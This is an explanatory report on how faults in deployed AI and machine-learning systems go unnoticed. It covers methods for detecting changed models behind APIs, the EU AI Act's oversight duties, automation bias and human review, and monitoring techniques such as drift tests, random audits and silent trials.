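Users again noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them, but complaints do not always indicate a fault. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied having changed it significantly since its release. People may become more critical as they use a model for harder work.

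A vendor's status page gives customers little information at first. Eight minutes after opening the notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October 2026, OpenAI had listed three affected parts of the API and promised an update. It had not indicated whether answers were slow, missing or wrong, so a hospital could not have used the notice to decide whether to recheck that morning's summaries.

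### How outsiders detect a changed model

Customers can test whether the model behind an API has changed by asking it the same set of questions every day and comparing the scores. One public project did this for five models but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test for APIs that return the model's probability for each possible next token.

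1. Every hour, a program sends the single letter "x" to the API. It asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. If the model gives a token a 74% chance of coming next, its log probability is the natural logarithm of 0.74, or −0.30.
2. The program averages each token's log probability over 24 replies, about a day's worth. One reply isn't enough, because the values fluctuate even if the model stays the same. Each request shares a computer with other people's requests, and the next one may run on different hardware.
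3. The program compares these averages with those for the 24 replies just before. For each token, it takes the size of the difference, ignoring the sign, and then averages over all the tokens:

S = average of |newer mean − older mean|

4. It flags a suspected change if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average for that endpoint, the address where a provider offers a particular model.

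Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.3, −1.6 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.4, −1.5 and −3.1 on Tuesday. Each has moved by 0.1, so S is 0.1. On Wednesday, the averages are −1.5, −0.4 and −4.7. They have moved by 1.1, 1.1 and 1.6 since Tuesday, so S is about 1.27. If S is normally 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second limit is 0.7, and Wednesday's value exceeds both limits.

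The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It distinguished altered from original models with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a set of algebra questions and 0.67 for a comparison of longer answers. The difference between 0.92 and 0.88 was within the uncertainty of the estimates. At GPT-4.1 prices, however, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

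Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Nine were among the 14 endpoints of one provider, Fireworks, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same wherever they run. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nebius, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

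### A detected change may be harmless

The test shows that something changed, but not what it was or whether the answers got worse. A provider may have retrained the model, edited a system prompt or moved to new chips. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text. A customer would have to rerun a test of its own task to find out whether an update made the model more or less accurate.

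A detected change also doesn't prove that a provider secretly switched to a cheaper model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a swapped model and changed behaviour at an endpoint where the provider believes it is still serving the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, such as default system prompts and repetition penalties. These settings tend to shift all the answers slightly, whereas sending some requests to another model produces a few answers that look unlike the advertised model's, so the paper's test looks for those individual answers.

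That approach might also suit accidental misrouting, which a test based on daily averages could easily miss. If 16% of requests had gone to the wrong servers for a whole day, only about four of the 24 hourly requests would have been affected. If each of those four differed by as much as in Wednesday's example, the average difference would be about 0.2, far below the limit of 1.0. The letter "x" may also be a poor probe for some faults, such as those that affect only long documents.

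Another limitation is that many APIs don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 23% did. A provider can also make the test more expensive, as happened in September 2025 when OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

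A later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for short prompts where two tokens were almost equally likely to start the reply. With its randomness set to zero, a model normally gives only one answer to a prompt, but these prompts still produced both tokens. A tiny change in the model can break the near-tie, so that one of the two stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

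In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement by the provider Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Customers could have learned of that change from the provider's changelog, but their software would have kept working whether or not they did.

### Which incidents become public

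Published incidents include only those that someone found and chose to disclose. In 2016, Wright and colleagues found only two earlier accounts of alert malfunctions, both more than 20 years old, although 27 of the 29 officers they surveyed had experienced malfunctions. David Bates, one of the researchers, called the known cases the "tip of the iceberg" in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*.

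Faults that add alerts are probably overrepresented among known faults. Suppose hospitals have 100 faults that add alerts and 100 that remove them, and staff discover 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Nine in ten known faults would then involve extra alerts, although both kinds were equally common. Typical durations are just as uncertain, because an undiscovered fault has no known end date. The fault in the lead alert entered the statistics only because the researchers looked through old logs for a fault that was already over.

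The public record of incidents also depends on what organisations choose to disclose. We know about the false zeros in Allegheny County's risk scores because the county was open about them. Anthropic states that it doesn't usually publish so much detail about its infrastructure, and Microsoft let researchers publish percentages but not the number of incidents. Choosing the vendor with the fewest published incidents would therefore favour vendors that disclose less, and a vendor with two candid postmortems may be more reliable than one with none.

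A systematic search avoids part of this problem because the researchers decide in advance what to watch and report how long they watched it. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. This rate covers changes of any kind, good or bad, at endpoints that return log probabilities. There is no comparable rate for harmful changes, which would require checking the answers too.

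## Who is responsible for checking: interviews and legal duties

Users and researchers found many of these faults by accident. Interviews suggest this is partly because the people who build, run and use a model often expect someone else to watch it. Lawmakers have begun to assign responsibility for checking, but they rely heavily on the reviewer, who can't see many of the faults.

### Interviews about hospital monitoring

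For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people, 19 of them in the United States. Ten were clinical informaticists, who manage data and software for patient care. The others were three clinicians, three computer scientists and five specialists in law or ethics.

Nearly all the interviewees discussed how models get worse over time, and many could describe a particular failure. But hospitals had usually discovered these failures by chance or through an improvised check. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital said that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, and that the hospital then decided to check at least once a year. Many organisations had dashboards, but there was little agreement on what they should measure. Owens and colleagues found no hospital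 with a structured, well-funded plan for maintaining its models.

One interviewee had worked in the IT department of an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff noticed only when a researcher said the data made no sense. The fault was in ordinary software, but any model that used those results as features would have computed its scores from wrong values.

This picture looks worse than the one from the survey by Chang and colleagues, in which 79% of hospitals did some evaluation or monitoring after launch. The two may be compatible, since a single annual check would probably count as monitoring in the survey. The interviewees may also have been more critical than most hospital staff, because they all did some academic research and the researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations.

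Interviewees gave reasons why maintenance gets so little attention. Hospitals fear being "left behind" if they adopt AI slowly. Junior engineers learn how a model works and then leave for better-paid jobs. Harm is also hard to recognise, because the patients were already ill. One informaticist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might see one such case now and another months later, and a colleague might have seen one last year, but nobody would connect the cases.

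Owens and colleagues also suspect "strategic ignorance", the sociologist Linsey McGoey's term for avoiding knowledge that would be damaging to have. A hospital that never measures a model's errors may find it easier to escape liability for them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The people quoted mostly describe haste, cost and overwork, which could leave models unmonitored even if everyone wanted to know about the errors.

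When the researchers asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees often named someone else. A computer scientist doubted it was machine-learning researchers' job, and thought hospital IT teams were too burdened with old software to do it. Another said IT departments were busy "keeping the lights on". That leaves the clinician who uses the model, which a legal expert compared to sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper.

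One informaticist proposed applying the rules for US hospital laboratories to AI. A laboratory must check locally that even a federally approved test works, and must name a director who is responsible for its testing. A similar director for AI would make one person responsible for checking, but that person would still need information from everyone else.

### The same gaps in banks and online shops

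*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* reports similar problems in organisations with more engineers. The study drew on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each group placed its own system on a poster of a typical pipeline, then described real incidents, including how the problem was discovered and how staff traced the cause.

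Broken or missing data was the most common kind of failure, and participants in six of the seven sessions described it. Teams in six sessions tracked the model's predictions, but teams in only two systematically measured the quality of the raw data when it arrived. A team could therefore see that its predictions had changed without knowing whether customers had changed or another team had sent bad data.

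Responsibility was often divided where one team passed data to another. Data engineers usually tested the tables they supplied, and the machine-learning team relied on those tests. In five sessions, participants had no diagram of how data moved through the whole system. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting where the source data entered the pipeline. Another found after a few months that one of its own filters had been excluding a quarter of its data.

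People held much of the knowledge needed to recognise a fault. A business analyst might know that a sales campaign explained an unusual week, but the monitoring software had no record of the campaign. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Relying on colleagues works only if they know what to expect and whom to tell.

Staff also disagreed about what counts as correct. If 10% of customers default, a data scientist may be satisfied with a model that predicts 10%, but a manager with enough staff to call only 5% of customers may think the same model is wrong. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not inspect dashboards or incident records, so they may have missed checks that nobody mentioned.

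### Which faults each group can see

Four groups usually each hold part of the knowledge needed to check a recommendation. The division below is typical, but a bank that builds its own models has no outside vendor, and a small hospital may have no data team.

| Group | What it can see | Faults it can often find | Faults it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its versions and the vendor's own tests | A bad new version, overloaded servers | A customer's field that has changed meaning, a threshold the customer set |
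| Data team | Tables, missing values and totals | A missing column, a table that has stopped updating | Plausible wrong values, a change to the vendor's model |
| Owner of the operational system | Requests, error messages, thresholds and screens | Time-outs, a display rule with the wrong setting | A wrong score in the right format |
| Reviewer | One case at a time, and sometimes the person concerned | A score that contradicts the file or what a caller says | Cases that never reach the queue, a change in the totals |

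The lender's failed lookup, which turned a customer's three late payments into zero, shows how all four groups can miss a fault. The vendor receives a valid request and computes the right score for the number in it. The data team checks the payment table, which is correct because the fault is in the lookup. The owner of the operational system sees a successful reply. The reviewer doesn't see the case because it has dropped out of the queue.

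To find this fault, someone has to compare the stored value with the value the model received. According to the focus groups, machine-learning engineers often monitored the values sent to the model. A hospital that buys a finished model may not employ anyone to do this, and the vendor may not have access to the stored records.

Reviewers also need a way to report a pattern. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many individual scores without discovering the broken queries. If each worker had recorded "score seems too low for this history", a data team could have counted the reports and looked for a common cause.

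### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. A hospital that buys a triage tool is normally a deployer. The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, asylum and criminal justice, and certain safety components of products. The European Commission estimated that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market, so many recommendations in everyday software fall outside these duties.

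As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education and asylum |
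| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private company could therefore keep using an old system for years without meeting the new requirements.

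The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. Deployers must:

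- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, as far as they control it;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions;
- suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it may present a risk as the Act defines it;
- keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

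These duties would help with many of the faults described earlier. But a silent failure gives the deployer little reason to suspect a risk, so the duty to suspend may not arise until someone finds the fault. Keeping logs for six months would also be too short for some investigations. The fault in the Brigham's amiodarone alert lasted more than three years, so the oldest surviving entries would have dated from after the fault began.

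Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, under a written plan. They depend partly on deployers for information, and a hospital that doesn't know its sepsis scores have become less accurate can't tell the vendor.

When a company builds a high-risk system on a rented model, the supplier may later change the model. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to providing the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The clause does not specifically mention notice of a new model version, so a careful customer would ask for that in the contract.

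One related duty already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff develop sufficient knowledge of AI. The duty was stricter before the 2026 amendments, when they had to ensure that their staff had that knowledge.

### Why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it places the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes of that bias. For example, a provider can redesign a screen, but it can't stop an insurer from giving each reviewer 400 claims a day.

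The two articles together may reduce this gap. A provider can identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions for use. For example, a provider could state that a proper review takes two minutes and that nobody should handle more than 180 cases a day. But it would have little commercial reason to, because the limit would make its product look less efficient. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that Article 26 should be read to give deployers their own duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes.

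Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a warning to the manual does not fulfil the provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider should therefore find out whether its measures work. The experiments on permanent warnings support their concern, since the warnings generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

Proving a breach would be difficult. A reviewer who accepts one wrong score may have relied on it too much, or may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake. A court would need evidence from many decisions, or an expert who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps. The time stamps would be weak evidence unless the reviews were implausibly short, as ProPublica reported at Cigna.

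It is hard to prove that automation bias led a reviewer to the wrong conclusion when the court may not know the right one either. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer's reviewer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't reduce the question to a percentage.

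The duty could also lead people to reject correct recommendations. The Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a cautious provider might design its screen to make people reject more recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that lawmakers may prefer human errors to errors that shift power to machines. But if the model is rarely wrong, the extra rejections would mostly harm people who had received a correct recommendation.

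### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this rule by buying a score from another firm and having an employee make the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely the applicant was to meet their payments and sent it to a bank, which decided on the loan. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

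The court feared a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Article 22 might then not cover the agency's score, even though the score largely settled the outcome. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this fact came from the German court that had referred the case. The ruling therefore leaves room for dispute about other scores. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the agency's score probably counts as the decision. That is much less clear if the bank refuses 60 after looking at their income and savings.

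Under the ruling, a firm that sells scores through an API may be making regulated decisions even if it never deals with the people it scores. Whether it is depends partly on how its customers use the scores. A firm that knows only how many requests it receives can't tell whether a customer's staff read the files or simply follow the score.

### Human review in US law

US lawmakers are also adding requirements for human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building rules for AI in government, including requirements for inventories, impact assessments and human review.

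Under a federal regulation on private Medicare health plans (42 CFR 422.566, in the version that took effect in 2024), a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a request before the plan denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The regulation sets the reviewer's qualifications but no minimum time for the review. It would keep software from issuing such a denial alone, but the plan could still give its doctors too many cases to review properly.

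### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Requiring human review may do harm if it makes a bad tool seem safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

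Green argues that these policies assume people can judge a tool's recommendations, which they mostly can't. In the research he reviews, people often accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones, and explanations don't reliably help. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. A government can nevertheless point to the reviewer when critics object to a tool's errors. As in Bainbridge's plants, staff must correct a system that their employer adopted because it does better than they do.

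Green's legal example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when deciding sentences. The court knew of concerns about the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences.

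Even a good reviewer may not be able to make up for a very inaccurate tool. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. If detectives reviewed 100 matches at that error rate, accepted the four correct ones and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, they would still accept about ten wrong matches. Roughly 70% of the matches they accepted would be wrong.

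Green therefore proposes that government agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If people are to oversee the tool, the agency would test whether they can do so, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would publish its findings, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Green models the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

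The best reply to Green is that capable reviewers catch some errors. He acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many wrong scores, and he thinks better designs, such as having people make their own judgment first, may help. The workers' success suggests that poor oversight results partly from working conditions, which an employer can change. But reviewers elsewhere may not do as well, so Green's demand for a test still seems reasonable.

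His proposal has two weaknesses. It places the burden of proof on the new tool, although the existing practice may also be full of errors that nobody has measured. A short test before launch may also be a poor guide to how well reviewers check after using a reliable system for a year. Spatola reports that people in his research who received direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency would need to repeat the test after launch to find out whether its staff were still checking.

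### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Green describes a case that fits this pattern, in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. These two officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for deciding to use such an inaccurate system.

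Review software makes it easy to blame the reviewer, because it records who clicked "accept". Suppose a silent failure makes 20 of a claims handler's 400 recommendations wrong one day, and she approves one that harms a customer. The log records her name and the time, but probably not that she had about a minute for each claim, that her screen showed the same false zero the model had received, or that nobody was responsible for checking the data feed.

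The AI Act places oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer, which should make it harder to treat her as the only person at fault. But an employer can still discipline her under its own rules. One computer scientist told Owens and colleagues that if a broad group of staff and patients approves a model and it goes wrong, they can "all share the blame together". Sharing responsibility this widely may be fairer to the reviewer, but it still leaves the hospital without anyone whose job is to check the model routinely.

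## Monitoring methods and the evidence that they work

People who monitor a model have to find faults that produce no error message. Published guidance recommends similar methods for hospitals, banks and online shops. Each method compares the model or its data with something else, such as last month's inputs, a patient's eventual diagnosis or a score saved before an update. A method won't find a fault that leaves its comparison unchanged, so an organisation needs several methods.

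### Silent trials and staged release

Shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, comes first. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether slow replies or too many alerts would make the system impractical. It can't test how staff would respond, because they never see the output.

A silent trial often reveals lower accuracy than the developers measured on old data, as Stanford found with all 12 of its laboratory models. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial from January to June 2024 of a model built for heart patients that predicts whether a child's stay will be short or long. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% accuracy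 on old data and 77.6% on 1,052 live admissions. The paper describes the live results as consistent with the earlier ones, although the error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 22.4%. A hospital should therefore decide before the trial the lowest accuracy it will accept.

The trial also has to run long enough to collect enough true cases. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, its length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*). If 1% of 1,000 monthly patients have the outcome, a month yields only ten true cases. The hospital also shows clinicians in advance how each alert threshold would affect their workload. In a ten-month illustrative example, raising the threshold cut alerts from 494 to 72 but also cut the share of cases caught from 75% to 19%.

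Silent trials have no standard form. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have paid them less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how hospitals conduct them. A vendor's statement that its model passed a silent trial therefore means little without details of how the trial was conducted.

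The next step is to release the model to a few users. For agents in pathology, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. A pilot can show how staff react and limits how many people a fault affects, but it can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in the first 200 cases.

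Organisations can test updates the same way, by running the new version silently beside the old one. At the lender described earlier, which scores customers on their late payments, this would have shown before the update went live that all 500 customers with three late payments would drop out of the review queue. The pathology paper also recommends considering new tests after changes to prompts, knowledge sources and permissions. However, a silent trial cannot find faults that begin after it ends.

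### Checks on the inputs

Once the model is live, the easiest checks to run are on its input data. A schema check confirms that each expected column is present, has the right data type and contains only permitted values. A freshness check measures how old the data are, and a completeness check counts missing values. In Toronto, the software calculates the share of missing and out-of-range values for each feature every night.

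A completeness check works only if it runs before other software fills the gaps. Once the lender's pipeline has replaced failed payment lookups with zeros, the check finds nothing missing. If the pipeline also records whether each lookup succeeded, the rise in failures from 0% to 10% is visible in those records. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues use such records, including whether a lookup found a match and when the pipeline last computed a feature. They note that modern data tools commonly provide these records.

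Freshness checks can miss stale data if they look only at the date the table was last saved. A nightly job that receives no new data may save the old copy again with today's date. The lender should also check the date of the newest payment in the table.

A check that covers a longer period can take longer to detect a sudden fault. Every night, the Toronto hospital recalculates its figures on changes in the data, using the whole previous month. If the share of zeros in a feature jumped overnight from 40% to 50%, the monthly figure would rise by only about a third of a percentage point the next morning. A daily figure would show the full ten-point rise, but in a small clinic it would also fluctuate by chance.

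None of these checks will find a plausible value with the wrong meaning, such as a count that now includes only payments more than 30 days late.

### Drift tests and the stability index

A drift test compares the distribution of a feature, or of the model's scores, with a reference period. Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this. It divides the values into bins and adds up the change in each:

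PSI = sum over bins of (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Here b is the share of cases in a bin during the reference period, and a is the share now. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary interpretation, in which an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

Suppose zeros in a feature rise from 40% to 50% of cases, and the index uses two bins, "zero" and "not zero".

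- Zero: (0.50 − 0.40) × ln(0.50 / 0.40) = 0.022
- Not zero: (0.50 − 0.60) × ln(0.50 / 0.60) = 0.018

The index is about 0.04, below the 0.1 that would trigger an alert. But if a failed lookup caused the rise in zeros, one in six customers who should have a value now has a zero. The index would not pass 0.1 until the share of zeros reached about 56%.

The usual thresholds don't depend on the number of cases. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases, provided the reference sample is much larger. With two bins and 10,000 cases, that average is 0.0001. An index of 0.04 is 400 times as large, so a team that compared it with the chance average instead of with 0.1 would find the fault on the first day.

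The lender's fault would be hard to detect even with that comparison, because a rise in zeros from 95% to 95.5% gives an index of only about 0.0006. With 10,000 cases, chance would produce a value that high about one day in 45, which isn't rare enough to stand out if the team tests many features every day.

The reference period also affects what a comparison can reveal. A comparison with last month's live data can't reveal training-serving skew. Yan and colleagues' hospital compares live features with those used in development, which could reveal skew that changes their distribution. Neither comparison is likely to reveal a stale table or a change that affects only how inputs relate to outcomes.

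### Alarms for harmless drift

Lowering the alert level finds more faults but also causes more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five drift detectors raised an alarm when nothing had changed. On each of 30 simulated days, a program drew a random batch of cases from the reference dataset itself. With 50 cases a day, the stability index (ten bins, alert level 0.2) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on none. The formula for chance explains the result for the smallest batches. It gives an index of about 0.18 (nine divided by 50) for a single feature, which is already close to the alert level, and the detector checks 14 features.

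A detector that raises few false alarms may also miss most of the drift. When Singh shifted people's ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised few false alarms but missed nearly all of the drift at its default settings.

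Testing more features produces more false alarms. A team that tests 200 unchanged features a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get ten false alarms a day on average. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real changes harder to detect. Singh says this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

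*KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor for clinical risk models on 48 artificial shifts. The monitor detected 40 of them, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest cut false alarms by more than four-fifths, but it also increased the average delay before a detection from about 1,800 patients to 3,400 and reduced detections from 41 to 38.

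A change in the data can also be real but harmless. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, the average age of its patients falls, and a drift test on age may raise an alarm every day even if the model is as accurate as before. Leest and colleagues note that drift and data-quality measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance. Knowing how much the model relies on the feature and what else happened that week helps engineers interpret an alarm. In an earlier review, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest and colleagues found that engineers often keep this knowledge in chat messages or personal notes, so the next person to receive the alarm may not have it.

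### Comparing recommendations with outcomes

Checking recommendations against ground truth is the most direct test, and it can detect a loss of accuracy whatever the cause. The Toronto hospital tracks sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true. Yan and colleagues suggest that clinicians choose in advance how far either measure may fall before someone adjusts the model.

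Overall accuracy can stay high even when a model fails badly in a small group. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, then its accuracy drops to 50% among the 5% who were born abroad. Overall accuracy falls only to 88%. The hospital in Toronto therefore breaks results down by characteristics such as age, sex, language and neighbourhood income. It can't break them down by race, because its records don't include race. Figures for small groups are also imprecise. With 20 true cases in a year, a measured sensitivity of 75% could easily be 19 percentage points too high or too low.

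Whether monitoring detects a problem also depends on what it measures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after its development. In one, the predicted risks became less accurate although the model still ranked patients about as well as before. In another, clinically important drift caused no obvious fall in overall performance.

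Outcomes often arrive late, so researchers have developed ways to estimate a model's current accuracy from older cases whose outcomes are known. These methods depend on knowing what has changed since then. Leest and colleagues tested two of them on a music service's model that predicts which subscribers will leave, comparing the estimated F1 score with the actual one.

| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of a method that assumes customers changed | Error of a method that assumes the data broke |
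|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers really listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed lookup set half of the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause and did worse than no estimate for the other. When both causes occurred together, assuming no change worked best. Leest and colleagues propose a method that combines the two causes, but someone first has to detect the broken lookup.

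Acting on recommendations can also make a good model look wrong, as when the lender's payment plans cut the default rate in the queue from 60% to 30%. To check the scores, the lender could choose 50 of the 500 queued customers at random and offer them no plan, but about 30 of them would then default instead of 15. A hospital couldn't withhold sepsis treatment in the same way. One of El Arab and colleagues' 18 studies showed that monitoring designed to allow for these effects could avoid harmful retraining, but Yan and colleagues call the problem an open research question.

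### Random audits of cases nobody reviewed

For cases that never reach a reviewer, ground truth may not arrive at all. An organisation can get some by having people examine a random sample. If a share p of the cases are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A sample must contain 299 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error when the error rate is 1%, and 1,497 cases when it is 0.2%. At two minutes a case, reviewing these samples takes about 10 and 50 hours, respectively. An auditor who examines 299 cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

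These figures are correct only if the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only 60% of them, she needs 498 cases instead of 299. She should also judge each case before seeing the score and use a source that the fault can't have affected, such as the lender's original payment ledger.

An organisation has to compare audits over time to find out whether a model has got worse, because finding one error shows only that errors exist. At the insurer whose queue contained 30 frauds each month while total fraud rose from 50 cases to 150, a random audit of 100 of the 900 unreviewed claims would find about two frauds in the first month and 13 in the later one.

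An audit sample should include some cases chosen purely at random. Naveed and colleagues suggest giving priority to uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases where monitors disagree. That may find more errors per hour, but it can miss a silent failure entirely. For example, the lender's false zero lowers a customer's score from 0.60 to 0.12, far from the threshold of 0.5, so an audit of only borderline scores would never include her.

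### Known cases sent through the live API

A team can also send invented cases through the live system and compare the results with saved answers. The lender could create a test customer with three late payments and check every hour that her score is 0.60 and that she appears in the queue. This would reveal within an hour that a new model was running with an old threshold. The test has to start where real requests start. If it sends the number of late payments straight to the model, it will pass even when the payment lookup is broken.

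One test request is not enough to reliably detect an intermittent fault. If the lookup fails for 10% of requests at random, the lender needs 29 test requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. In August 2025, when Anthropic was sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, a customer would have needed 373 requests for a 95% chance that at least one was misrouted, and a misrouted request might still have received a good answer.

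A language model's wording varies, so the test has to check the content of its answers. An insurer could save 50 claims, have the model summarize them again, and check that each summary still mentions the policy exclusions. This complements the cheaper tests for whether a vendor has changed its model. But saved cases become less representative as real ones change, and they can't show that more customers have begun to default.

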